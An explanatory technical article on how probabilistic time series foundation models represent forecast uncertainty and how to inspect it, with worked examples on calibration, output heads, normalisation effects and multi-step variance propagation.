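# How probabilistic forecasting models represent uncertainty, and how to inspect it

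## What a probabilistic forecast claims and what would support the claim

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity demand or a shop's daily sales. A point forecast gives one number for each future measurement. A probabilistic forecast gives the values each measurement might take and their probabilities, which a planner needs when an unlikely outcome would be expensive. Meteorologists developed much of the methodology for judging such forecasts, according to *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). By 2007, the Bank of England was issuing its quarterly inflation forecasts in this form.

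Large neural networks now produce some probabilistic forecasts. Such a network outputs a range of values, but the output doesn't show how the range was produced. The range may depend on something the network computed about the input series, or it may have a default width, fixed in training, that happens to be right on average. It takes several kinds of evidence to tell which is the case.

### Forecasts and the models that make them

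A forecaster takes the most recent values of a series (the context) and forecasts the next several values (the horizon). For each step of the horizon, it assigns probabilities to the possible values, which form the predictive distribution. Quantiles are a convenient way to describe this distribution. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile with probability 90%. Two quantiles bound a prediction interval, so the 5% and 95% quantiles give a 90% interval, and the 10% and 90% quantiles give an 80% interval.

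An interval of this kind is a claim about frequency, and a single outcome can hardly refute it. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies over many forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery treat calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, so we can measure it before the outcomes arrive. They advise looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

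Developers train a time series foundation model once, on a large and mixed collection of series, and users then apply it to new series without retraining. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the older practice, in which a researcher chose a model for each application, estimated its parameters from the available series, and re-estimated them as new data arrived. A foundation model's parameters stay fixed, and it forecasts from the context it is given, much as a language model works from a prompt.

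A current example is TimesFM-3, which Google Research introduced on 31 August 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports that the model has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic time points. For each future step it outputs nine quantiles, from the 10% to the 90%, so the widest interval a user can read directly from the output is the 80% interval. "Width", unless qualified, means the distance between those two quantiles. Other foundation models output the parameters of a density or generate whole possible futures, two of the forms that the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) covers.

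The network passes the context through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one position. The output head is the last layer or layers, which turn a hidden state into a predictive distribution.

### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

A forecast can be uncertain because the series itself is random, so that even someone who knew the process exactly could not predict the next value with certainty. This is noise uncertainty, which much of the literature calls aleatoric. A forecast can also be uncertain because the forecaster has too little information about the process, which is called model uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty. For example, ten observed values may not be enough to tell a quiet series from a volatile one that happened to start quietly. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman,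 2019) is the standard introduction to the two kinds.

As a rule of thumb, more data reduces model uncertainty but not noise uncertainty. Measuring an additional feature and supplying it as input can reduce noise uncertainty too, according to *JUCAL* (2026). Whether an uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge, a difficulty that *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) connects with the old dispute between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the distinction more strongly, arguing that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean more things than two concepts can cover.

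The width of a predictive distribution combines both kinds of uncertainty. According to *ProbFM* (2026), forecasters that output a mixture of standard distributions cannot separate the two, and the same is true of those that output a list of nine quantiles. An experimenter can still use the distinction by generating artificial series, raising the noise or shortening the history, and seeing how the width responds to each change.

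### Two forecasters with the same coverage

Suppose the values in a series are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on rough days. Half the days are calm and half are rough. The context shows which type of day is coming, because the hours before it are already calm or rough.

A normal variable stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. Forecaster A therefore reports 90% intervals that reach 1.645 either side of zero on calm days and 4.935 on rough ones. Forecaster B reports the same interval every day, with a half-width *c* that makes the average come out right:

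½ P(|Z| ≤ *c*) + ½ P(|Z| ≤ *c*/3) = 0.90

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and the solution is *c* ≈ 3.85.

| | Half-width, calm days | Half-width, rough days | Coverage, calm days | Coverage, rough days | Coverage, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1.645 | 4.935 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Forecaster B | 3.85 | 3.85 | nearly 100% | 80% | 90% |

On calm days, B's interval is more than twice as wide as it needs to be, and only about one outcome in eight thousand falls outside it. On rough days, one outcome in five falls outside, which is twice the stated rate. These errors cancel when coverage is averaged over all days. This is a general weakness of average coverage. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) also describes how overconfidence in some regions can offset underconfidence in others.

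B would be the right forecaster if the context did not show the type of day. The difference between calm and rough days would then be part of the noise, and a fixed interval of 3.85 would be correct. B's fault is that its interval stays the same width even though the context does show the type of day. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about foundation models, that a model could be well calibrated and still predict the overall distribution of the data for every input.

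Average sharpness is an unreliable way to catch this. At the 90% level A is sharper, with a mean distance between its outer quantiles of 6.58 against B's 7.70. But suppose B always reports the long-run distribution of all days together, so that its other quantiles are also right on average. The mean distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles is then 5.13 for A and 5.16 for B, a difference too small to notice in real data. With these quantiles, one can tell the two forecasters apart only by sorting the days by type.

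Statisticians have long known of such cases. In one simulation, Gneiting and colleagues drew a new mean on each of 10,000 occasions, then drew the outcome from a distribution with that mean and variance 1. An ideal forecaster reports this distribution each time. A "climatological" forecaster always reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, yet the standard graphical check of calibration cannot distinguish the two. The climatological forecaster misses changes in the mean, rather than changes in the spread as B does.

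US regulators judged a bank's risk model by counting misses, the days out of the last 250 on which losses exceeded the model's 1% quantile. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) examined how well such counts detect a model with the wrong spread. Lopez simulated returns whose variance changed from day to day and tested a model that assumed a constant variance, equal to the true long-run average. A statistical test based on the number of misses rejected that model in only 21% of 1,000 simulations. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) had argued that coverage over the whole period is too weak a criterion when variance changes, and Lopez adapted a stricter test from that paper that also checks whether misses cluster. It rejected the constant-variance model in 25% of simulations. These rates are low partly because even a correct model produces only two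 or three misses in 250 days. With a short record of outcomes, coverage tests are therefore unlikely to expose a forecaster like B.

### Four questions for an inspector

Matching coverage was not enough to separate A from B, so an inspector of a real forecaster has more than one thing to ask:

1. Do the stated probabilities match the outcomes?
2. Does the width change when the real uncertainty changes?
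3. Do the hidden states carry the relevant quantity, which in the example is the standard deviation of the coming day?
4. Does the forecast depend on that quantity as the hidden states carry it?

Checking a forecast's probabilities against outcomes requires only a record of both. Checking its width against the real uncertainty requires series whose real uncertainty is known, which are usually synthetic. To check whether hidden states contain information about a quantity, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts the quantity from the hidden states. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025), for example, applies probing to seven properties of series, including a shift in variance. To test whether the forecast depends on a hidden state, researchers use an intervention, which means they deliberately change that state during the computation and observe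 the effect on the forecast.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. B is calibrated on average, but its interval width never changes. Conversely, a forecaster that always reports 1.2 standard deviations either side as its 90% interval covers only 77% of outcomes, on calm and rough days alike, even though its width changes in exact proportion to the spread of outcomes. Multiplying every width by the same factor would fix this forecaster but not B, because any factor that widens B's interval on rough days also widens it on calm days.

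A responsive width also does not prove that the hidden states carry the standard deviation. TimesFM-3 normalises each series so that series of very different sizes reach the layers on a common scale. If a network divides the context by its standard deviation before the first layer and multiplies the forecast by the same number at the end, then multiplying a calm context by three leaves the hidden states unchanged but makes the width three times as large. The rescaling outside the layers causes the entire difference in width. The width can also follow another quantity that is correlated with the standard deviation. If rough days tend to have high values, hidden states that carry only the level of the series could produce the right widths as long as that correlation holds.

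The most direct evidence is against the inference that a model uses a quantity because its hidden states carry it. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested nine foundation models on synthetic series with known properties such as trend slope, oscillation frequency and dependence on past values. They first trained linear probes to estimate each property from the hidden states, and compared them with a reference observer given the form of the process and its other parameters. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, the probe's correlation with the true value was more than 0.95 times the reference observer's. They then built pairs of histories that differed in one property but shared the same random noise, and measured how much the forecast changed between the two. In the median case, the part of the change that matched the correct pattern was only 0.46 times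 the change in the reference forecast. Three models' forecasts moved in the wrong direction when the trend slope changed. Direct edits to the hidden states produced the right response, so the later layers were capable of it, but changing the input often moved the hidden states in a different direction from those edits.

Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, found a similar gap in Toto, a forecaster for measurements from computer systems. They studied burstiness, the largest deviation in a stretch of the series relative to its usual spread. They took series with little burstiness ahead and blended in hidden states from a very bursty series or, for comparison, from a randomly chosen one. States from the bursty series raised the probe's reading more often than states from the random one in all five repetitions. But the states from the bursty series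 made the forecast burstier in fewer than half the cases, on average, at every strength of blending. The bursty and random series may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a matched comparison would give.

Neither study measured width, so it remains open whether the same gap exists for uncertainty. *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) comes closer to that subject. It trained networks on synthetic series whose volatility changes at random, and its probes could recover the hidden volatility process. The paper describes its probes and interventions together as only a partial identification of the mechanism.

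### Conditions unlike the test data

Average calibration is enough for many purposes if the future resembles the test data, but it may not hold if conditions change. If rough days go from one in two to nine in ten, A's coverage stays at 90%, but B's falls from 90% to 82% even though B itself hasn't changed.

Such changes occur in real forecasting. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests recalibration, in which a small correction learned from past forecasts adjusts the stated probabilities of later ones. The correction removed 67% of the average calibration error when the researchers fitted it to randomly drawn stretches of each dataset, and 37% when they fitted it to the earliest fifth and applied it to later data, as a user would have to. A likely reason for the difference is that the errors shift over time.

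A's good record doesn't show how well A would perform on a new kind of day, because at least two versions of A could have produced it. One multiplies the standard deviation of the recent hours by 1.645 to get the half-width. The other classifies the context as calm or rough and outputs one of two stored half-widths. The two versions give identical forecasts on calm days and ordinary rough days, so no record of such days, however long, can distinguish them. On a day with a standard deviation of 5, the first version outputs a half-width of 8.2 and still covers 90% of outcomes, while the second outputs 4.935 and covers 68%, not far above B's 56%. To tell which version A is, an inspector has to test it on new kinds of days or examine what the network computes.

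## Trace the reported width back through the model

One way to examine what the network computes is to take a reported width and work backwards from it. Most foundation models first normalise the context, dividing it by some measure *s* of its size, and at the end multiply the output head's quantiles by *s* to return to the original units. The reported width is therefore a product:

width = *s* × (width in normalised units)

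The first factor comes from simple arithmetic on the context, usually with no learned parameters. Only the second factor can reflect what the layers compute about the series, and the type of output head limits how it can do so.

### Four kinds of output head

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* groups forecasting models by what the head produces. You can compute F(*y*), the probability that the future value is at most *y*, from each kind of output, and then compute the quantiles from F.

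| Head | Output for each future step | Training loss | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric density | Parameters of a density | Negative log-likelihood | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1, Moirai-MoE, Toto 1.0 |
| Bins | A probability for each interval of values | Cross-entropy | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
| Direct quantiles | Values at a fixed list of probability levels | Pinball loss | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 |
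| Sampled trajectories | One possible future per random draw | Flow matching or diffusion denoising | Sundial, TimeDiT |

A parametric head outputs the parameters θ of a density p(*y*; θ), and F(*y*) is the area under the density up to *y*. Training minimises −log p(*y*; θ) at the observed value *y*, so the loss is low when the density there is high. Averaged over many outcomes, the loss is lowest when the density equals the true one, provided the chosen family contains it.

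*Lag-Llama* (Rasul, Ashok et al., 2023) uses the Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. The model's head outputs a mean, a scale and the degrees of freedom, which determine how heavy the tails are. An inspector can read the scale directly, but the width also depends on the degrees of freedom. The distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles is 3.28 scale units with three degrees of freedom, and falls towards 2.56, the value for a normal distribution, as the degrees of freedom increase.

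The width is harder to trace when a model outputs a mixture of distributions. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), the Moirai 1 paper, combines a Student-t, a log-normal, a negative binomial and a narrow normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.001. The head outputs a weight for each component and the remaining parameters. Moirai 1 can therefore narrow a forecast either by shrinking the scale of the Student-t or by moving weight to the narrow normal. If the narrow normal has more than 80% of the weight and the rest lies evenly on either side of it, the 10% and 90% quantiles both fall inside the narrow normal, and the width is close to zero however wide the other components are. An inspector who tracked only the Student-t scale would miss this. *Moirai-MoE* (2024) also predicts mixture parameters, and Toto 1.0 uses a mixture of Student-t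 distributions. For all of these models, one has to compute the width numerically from the full mixture.

A binned head divides the range of values into intervals and outputs a probability *p*ₖ for each. F(*y*) is the sum of the probabilities of the bins below *y*. The loss is −log *p*ₖ for the bin that contained the outcome, so training pushes probability towards the bins where outcomes fall. In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) used this head to train ordinary language-model architectures on time series, with bins in place of words. They point out that the loss penalises probability in the bin next to the correct one as much as probability in a bin far away, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. It had learned this on the three datasets they plotted, where the sampled values formed connected distributions of various shapes, some with more than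 one peak.

A binned head outputs the whole distribution for the next step, so an inspector can see any second peak that the width alone wouldn't show. For later steps, Chronos-T5 draws a value and feeds it back as input, so the widths at those steps are computed from samples. TabPFN-TS spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin, which makes the cumulative distribution function F piecewise linear rather than a step function.

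Direct quantile heads output the 10% quantile, the 20% quantile and so on as separate numbers. The pinball loss for a quantile *q* at level τ is

τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*

At the 90% level, the loss is 0.9 for an outcome one unit above *q* and 0.1 for an outcome one unit below. A small increase in *q* reduces the loss for outcomes above it and increases the loss for outcomes below it. The two effects balance when 90% of outcomes fall below *q*, which makes *q* the 90% quantile.

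With this head, the width is a subtraction, and the model has no separate parameter for spread. If the last operation is linear, each quantile is a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state *h*, plus a constant. The width in normalised units is then

(*w*₉₀ − *w*₁₀) · *h* + constant

where *w*₁₀ and *w*₉₀ are the weight vectors of the two quantiles. The difference between these vectors is the one direction in *h* along which the width changes. An inspector can read this direction from the model's weights without running a single forecast, although it does not show how the earlier layers arrived at *h*. The head gives no information beyond its outermost quantiles unless the model has an additional continuous head, and the loss alone doesn't keep the quantiles in order.

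Sundial and TimeDiT output no description of a distribution at all. Each run turns a set of random numbers into one possible future, and the user estimates F(*y*) as the share of sampled futures at or below *y*. Sundial learns by flow matching. In the common form of this method, training draws random noise ε and a number *t* between 0 and 1, blends the noise with the real outcome as *z* = (1 − *t*)ε + *ty*, and minimises

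‖*v*(*z*, *t*, context) − (*y* − ε)‖²

where *v* is the network's output. The loss is lowest when *v* equals the average direction from noise to outcome at each blended point. Following these directions from pure noise then produces futures with the same distribution as the real ones. TimeDiT relies on a related method, diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise step by step.

For a single normally distributed value with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a perfectly trained flow turns the noise ε into μ + σε. The spread σ is therefore how much the output changes per unit change in the starting noise. An inspector can measure it by keeping the context fixed, changing the noise and recording how far the forecast moves.

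Sampling also adds error to the width. For a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated width is about 20% of the true width with 20 samples and about 9% with 100. Ansari and colleagues estimated quantiles from 20 sampled futures when they evaluated Chronos. Twenty samples are reasonable for an average over many forecasts, but too few to tell whether one forecast is 10% wider than another.

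### What a Gaussian head learns

The normal, or Gaussian, distribution is the simplest parametric head, with one parameter for the centre and one for the spread. Pessoa, Campitelli and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba time series forecasting with uncertainty propagation*, trained such a forecaster with two networks, one for the mean μ and one for the standard deviation σ. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of one outcome is

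½((*y* − μ)/σ)² + log σ

The first term is large when σ is small compared with the error, and the second is large when σ is large. To find the σ that balances them, fix μ, average over the possible outcomes and set the derivative with respect to σ to zero:

σ² = E[(*y* − μ)²] = Var(*y*) + (E[*y*] − μ)²

The σ² that minimises the loss is the expected squared error, which is the variance of the series plus the square of the model's error in the mean. Suppose a value has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the model predicts a mean of 11. The best σ² is then 1 + 1 = 2, so the width is 3.62 instead of the correct 2.56. A series with twice the noise variance and a correctly predicted mean would produce the same width.

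Using two networks does not change this, because the σ network still learns the size of the μ network's errors. Pessoa and colleagues wanted to know whether an existing forecaster's errors, about 8% on electricity data and 18% on road traffic, came from poor predictions or from the normal spread of the data. Their intervals of two standard deviations either side of μ contained about 95% of outcomes on both benchmarks. This shows that σ matched the size of the errors, but it doesn't answer their question, because inaccurate predictions with a correspondingly large σ would also give 95%.

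The expectation in this derivation averages over all training cases that give the head the same hidden state. If the calm and rough days of the earlier example, with variances of 1 and 9, produce the same hidden state, the best σ² is 5 on every day. Missing information affects the other heads in the same way. A quantile head, for instance, learns the quantiles of calm and rough days combined. But it fits each quantile separately, so an error in its median need not shift the outer quantiles, whereas every quantile of a Gaussian head depends on the same μ and σ.

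The formula also holds only for the training data. A network that has partly memorised its training series makes smaller errors on them than on new ones, so its σ will be too small for the new ones. Some designs, such as evidential heads, add outputs meant to separate noise in the data from uncertainty in the model.

### The scale that goes around the network

Chronos-T5 normalises a context of *C* values by dividing it by the mean of their absolute values:

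*s* = (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*_C|) / *C*

As with the models described earlier that rescale outside their layers, multiplying the context by 10 therefore leaves the hidden states unchanged and, with the same random draws, makes the interval exactly 10 times as wide. A probe trained to find the original scale of the series in these hidden states would fail, even though the width changes in exact proportion to that scale.

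Lag-Llama is an exception. Rasul and colleagues subtract the context's median and divide by its interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, but they also give the network the context's original mean and variance as inputs. The hidden states can therefore carry the absolute scale, and multiplying the series by 10 need not make the width exactly 10 times as large. You can easily check whether a model behaves like Chronos-T5 or Lag-Llama by rescaling a series and comparing the hidden states.

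Normalisation can make a forecaster look more responsive than its layers are. For example, a model might divide by the context's standard deviation and then always output the same normalised width, 2.56. Its widths would be correct for any series whose spread stays constant, although the layers do nothing to adjust them.

The model reports the wrong width when the spread changes within the context. Suppose the values are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first half of the context and 3 in the second, and the larger spread is going to continue. The standard deviation of the whole context is √5 ≈ 2.24, and the model reports a width suited to that value instead of 3. To get the right width, the layers have to detect that recent values vary more than the context as a whole and multiply the usual normalised width by 1.34. If the halves came in the opposite order, the layers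 would have to multiply it by 0.45.

This suggests testing the model by swapping the two halves of a context. The mean absolute value, standard deviation and interquartile range do not depend on the order of the values, so *s* stays the same and any change in the width must come from the layers. In a seasonal series, each half should contain a whole number of cycles, or the swap also shifts the seasonal pattern.

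A single extreme value can affect the width in the same way. If 511 values have a mean absolute value of 1 and one more value is 500, *s* nearly doubles, to 1.97. The forecast interval also nearly doubles in width, unless the smaller normalised values lead the layers to output a narrower normalised interval. Dividing by the interquartile range, as Lag-Llama does, largely avoids this problem, because one extreme value hardly moves the 25% and 75% quantiles.

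### When a bin is wider than the noise

In Chronos-T5, normalisation and the binned head together limit the widths that the model can report. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, of which two are markers and 4,094 stand for bins. The bin centres are evenly spaced from −15 to 15 in normalised units. In the original units, Ansari and colleagues give the distance between neighbouring centres as

30*s* / (4,094 − 1)

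For a series that stays around 1,000, *s* is about 1,000 and the bin centres are about 7.3 units apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each bin spans more than seven standard deviations, so nearly all observations fall into one bin or two neighbouring ones. When they fall into one bin, the network receives the same token repeatedly, as it would for a series with no noise.

The output has the same limitation. The correct width is 2.56, but every sampled value is a bin centre, so two sampled values are either equal or at least 7.3 apart. Software that interpolates between samples may report a width in between, but that extra detail would come from the interpolation. Training with these bins can't fix the problem, because the information is lost before the first layer.

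The series' level causes this, since the noise is ordinary. Subtracting 1,000 from every value reduces *s* to about 0.8, the mean absolute value of standard normal noise. The centres are then about 0.006 apart, close enough to represent the noise easily. Adding a constant to a series doesn't change its true uncertainty, so checking whether the reported width changes is a good test of any model that normalises by the mean absolute value. For series with a large scale and small variance, Ansari and colleagues suggest standardising the values before passing them to Chronos.

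They also showed that the model works well when the bins are fine enough. They tested Chronos-T5 on two series of pure Gaussian noise, with means of 0 and 100, and its 80% interval matched the true one in both. In the series with a mean of 100, the bin centres are only about 0.73 apart, and the noise was several times larger than that spacing.

A small *s* instead limits the range of the forecast. Chronos-T5 cannot output a value beyond 15*s* in either direction, so no interval can be wider than 30*s*. In a series that is zero except for a spike of height 1 every 20 steps, *s* is 1/20 and the largest value the model can represent is 0.75, so its interval cannot include the next spike, however certain that spike is. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which increasing *s* extends the range but makes the resolution coarser.

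Uneven bins can partly solve this problem. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (2025) compares evenly spaced bins with two arrangements that have more bins near zero and fewer at the extremes. The normalisation determines which values fall in the fine bins. If the model divides by the mean absolute value, a series around 1,000 with little noise has normalised values close to 1, outside the finest bins around zero.

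### Changing the head and keeping the layers

If the width depended mainly on the kind of head, replacing the head would change the calibration. Adler and colleagues replaced the quantile heads of five pretrained models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They trained new heads to turn the hidden states from each model's pretrained layers into forecasts. One head was Gaussian, one was Student-t, and one was a mixture of Gaussian, Student-t, log-normal and Laplace distributions. As a control, they also retrained a quantile head on the same data, and it forecast as well as the original.

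Adler and colleagues compared the heads on six datasets, including hourly product reviews, blood glucose readings and monthly patent counts. The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar calibration errors. The Gaussian heads were clearly worse and consistently underconfident, meaning their intervals contained more outcomes than they should. They speculate that the Gaussian distribution is too inflexible, but did not test this.

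The likelihood formula suggests how inflexibility could lead to underconfidence in particular. Take the calm and rough days again, with hidden states that do not show which is coming. The outcomes then come from a mixture with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. A Gaussian head fits the variance, 5, and the rough days account for most of it. The resulting intervals are too wide in the middle of the distribution:

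| Stated probability of the interval | Share of outcomes inside |
|---|---|
| 20% | 29% |
| 40% | 53% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 83% |

These are the four levels that Adler and colleagues averaged to measure over- and underconfidence. A Student-t or mixture head can match the peak and the tails separately, and a quantile head makes no assumption about the shape, so none of them has to make the middle intervals too wide to account for the tails. Heavy-tailed errors are common in real series, so this is a plausible cause of the result, but a direct test would need the shape of the errors on each of the six datasets.

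The experiment indicates that the hidden states already contain the information the heads need. Three quite different heads, trained afterwards on data unrelated to the test sets, reached about the same calibration from the same hidden states. To find the source of the width, it therefore makes sense to spend more time on the layers before the head than on the head itself. However, all five models were trained with quantile losses, which reward hidden states that help predict the spread. The hidden states of a network trained only to predict the mean might not contain the same information.

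The calibration measures also don't show how much the hidden states contribute. Like forecaster B, a head with a fixed normalised width could score well on average, especially since normalisation adjusts the width to each series outside the head. Two heads with the same average calibration could still report quite different widths on the same day, and comparing their widths forecast by forecast would show whether they do. Another useful control would be to train the same heads on hidden states from an untrained network with the same normalisation. If those heads were calibrated nearly as well, the original result would be weak evidence about what the pretrained layers compute.

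### A model whose variance is a sum of known parts

Another approach is to design the model so that its variance has a readable formula. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeES*, built a forecaster that represents the future as a sum of waves with random weights. The value at future step *n* is

*X*ₙ = (1/√*M*) Σₖ *A*(*n*, *k*) *W*ₖ e^(2πi*kn*/*M*)

The exponential term is a wave that completes *k* cycles in *M* steps. A small neural network predicts its amplitude *A*(*n*, *k*) from the context, separately for each future step. *W*ₖ is a random complex number from a normal distribution, drawn once for each sampled future. The random numbers are independent, so the variances of the waves add up:

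Var(*X*ₙ) = (1/*M*) Σₖ |*A*(*n*, *k*)|² σₖ²

where σₖ is the standard deviation of *W*ₖ. Each term is one frequency's contribution to the forecast variance at one step. For real-valued series the constant in front is slightly different, but the variance is still a sum. Ye and colleagues compared the formula with the spread of 4,000 sampled futures on a batch of test data. The average variance was 1.310 by the formula and 1.307 in the samples, a difference small enough to come from sampling alone.

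They then applied the formula to forecasts of an electricity transformer's oil temperature and six load measurements. With 85 frequencies, an even split would give each 1.18% of the variance. The weekly wave contributed 1.51% for oil temperature and between 0.44% and 1.05% for the loads, which is consistent with oil temperature changing slowly. The trend, which is the slowest component, contributed between 1.6% and 2.6% in all seven series. No listed share exceeds 2.6%, so no single frequency accounts for much of a forecast's width.

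A variance can be easy to read from the model and still be wrong, and the way TimeES is trained gives some reason for concern. During training, Ye and colleagues draw 100 futures and fit their average to the outcome. If the fit uses squared error, the expected loss is the squared error of the predicted mean plus one hundredth of the predicted variance. The only direct effect of this loss on the variance is to push it slightly towards zero, so it doesn't favour a variance that matches the real spread.

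The width must then come mostly from the structure of the model. In the transformer example, the learned σₖ stayed within about 4% of their starting values, so the variance depends mainly on the amplitudes. The amplitudes also determine the mean, so a forecast with larger predicted waves tends to have a larger variance, whether or not the series is noisier at that point. On nine benchmarks, TimeES reduced the continuous ranked probability score, an error measure for whole distributions, by 17% on average. Better centres could account for much of that gain, because the score improves when either the centre or the width does, and the squared error of the forecasts fell by 19%.

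The frequency labels are also less definite than they look in the formula. Infinitely many combinations of amplitudes and random weights can describe the same process. Ye and colleagues show that if a term's amplitude changes over time, the term can reproduce a wave of a different frequency. The "weekly" share of the variance may therefore include non-weekly oscillations, and another trained version of the model might divide the same total differently.

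Other limits come from the assumptions and the data. The normal distribution of the random weights restricts the tails of each forecast. The usual method of selecting frequencies, which keeps those with the most energy, may work poorly on very noisy series. The model also needs enough data to estimate an amplitude for every step and frequency. The standard deviation of its score across training runs was 0.172 on an influenza dataset with 966 time steps, but less than 0.01 on the transformer data, which has 17,420 time steps.

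## Follow the uncertainty from one forecast step to the next

Tracing a width back through the output head explains the forecast for one step. Over a longer horizon, the width at each step should also include uncertainty about the steps before it. Older statistical models carry this uncertainty forward with an explicit formula, so they are a useful standard for neural forecasters.

### A model with an explicit formula

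The Kalman filter applies to a series that depends on a quantity nobody observes directly. The quantity *x* changes linearly with some noise *w*, and each observation *y* measures it with further noise *v*:

*x*ₜ = *A* *x*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *v*ₜ

*Q* is the covariance of *w*, and *R* is the covariance of *v*. The filter keeps an estimate of *x* and the covariance *P* of the error in that estimate. At each time step it predicts the new *x*, then corrects the prediction with the new observation:

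*M* = *A* *P* *A*ᵀ + *Q*

*K* = *M* *C*ᵀ (*C* *M* *C*ᵀ + *R*)⁻¹

new *P* = (*I* − *K* *C*) *M*

*M* is the error covariance before the correction, and *K* is the weight that the correction gives to the observation. The variance of the next observation is *C* *M* *C*ᵀ + *R*. To forecast further ahead, the filter repeats the prediction and skips the correction, because there is no observation to correct with.

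In the simplest case, the local-level model, *x* is a level that drifts by a random amount at each step, so *A* and *C* are both 1. Suppose *Q* and *R* are also 1. The correction then turns *M* into *M*/(*M* + 1), the next prediction adds 1, and *M* settles at the value where the two balance:

*M* = *M*/(*M* + 1) + 1, so *M*² = *M* + 1 and *M* ≈ 1.618

The variance of the next observation is 1.618 + 1 = 2.618. Five steps ahead, the level has drifted four more times, which raises the variance to 6.618 and the interval's width from 4.15 to 6.59. A filter that starts with no information about the level quickly approaches these variances. Its variance for the next observation is 3 after one observation, 2.667 after two and 2.625 after three.

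The covariance formulas contain no observed values, so with fixed *A*, *C*, *Q* and *R*, the interval width depends on how many observations have arrived, not on how much they varied. The formulas also apply equally to real and invented observations. If software adds the filter's own forecast to the context and runs the correction on it, the estimated level doesn't change, because the forecast matches it exactly, but *P* shrinks as if new information had arrived. The forecast variance then stays at 2.618 at every step, and the 80% interval for five steps ahead contains only 58% of outcomes. Several neural forecasters do something similar.

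### The correct widths for an autoregressive series

The problem is easier to follow in a series without an unobserved level. In an autoregressive series, each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus new noise. Take a multiple of 0.9 and noise with variance 1:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9 *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ₊₁

The forecast error at step 1 is the noise, with variance 1. Step 2 carries over nine tenths of that error and adds its own noise, so its variance is 0.81 × 1 + 1 = 1.81. Each further step multiplies the variance by 0.81 and adds 1.

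| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct standard deviation | 1 | 1.345 | 1.570 | 1.851 | 2.150 | 2.294 |

As the forecast extends further ahead, its width approaches the standard deviation of the series, because the context contains almost no information about values far enough ahead. A forecaster that has learned this process exactly can still report the wrong width from step 2 onwards, depending on how it computes the steps after the first.

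### How neural forecasters reach the later steps

One way to carry uncertainty from one step to the next is to simulate possible futures, called trajectories. The model draws a value from its distribution for step 1, adds it to the context, forecasts step 2, and continues in the same way until the trajectory is complete. The software repeats this many times and computes the quantiles for each step from the set of trajectories. Among neural forecasters, the method goes back to DeepAR. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepAR as a pioneer in using a recurrent network to estimate the parameters of a distribution at each time step. Toto also samples trajectories. In the autoregressive series, the values drawn for step 1 have variance 1, and the model multiplies each by 0.9 and adds fresh noise with variance 1. The trajectories therefore have variance 1.81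 at step 2, which is the correct value.

Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM instead add a single value for each step, the median or mean of the forecast. If the autoregressive series stands at 10, the median for step 1 is 9. The model receives this 9 as if it were an observation, so its forecast for step 2 has a mean of 8.1, which is correct, and a standard deviation of 1, which would be correct if the 9 had been observed but is too small for a forecast value. The spread restarts at 1 in this way each time a value is fed back.

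These models output a block of steps at a time, 64 for Chronos-Bolt and up to 128 for the version of TimesFM that Adler and colleagues tested. The spread can be correct within the first block, but it falls back to 1 at the start of the next. In the autoregressive series, it then takes about eleven steps to get within 5% of the correct value again, so the spread is too narrow for most of the later steps with blocks of 16, but for fewer than a tenth of them with blocks of 128. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus noise, the spread never returns to the correct value. With noise of variance 1 and blocks of 64, the reported standard deviation at step 128 is 8, and the correct one is 11.3.

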